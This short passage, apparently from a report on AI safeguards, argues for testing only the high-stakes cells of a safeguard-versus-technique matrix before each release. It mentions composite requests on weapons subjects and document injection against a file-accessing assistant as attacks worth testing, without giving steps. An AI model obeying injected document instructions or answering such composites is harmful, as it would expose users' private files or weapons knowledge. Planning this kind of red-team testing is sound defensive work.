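Measuring all 30 cells for every new model would be wasteful, because most of the "No" entries follow from how the safeguard works. Account monitoring, for example, does not apply to a private computer. Testing is more useful where a wrong entry could do serious harm and the result is likely to change, such as composites on weapons subjects or document injection against an assistant with access to private files. A developer could test those cells before each release and leave the others as expert opinions, marked with their dates, until the safeguard or the technique changes.
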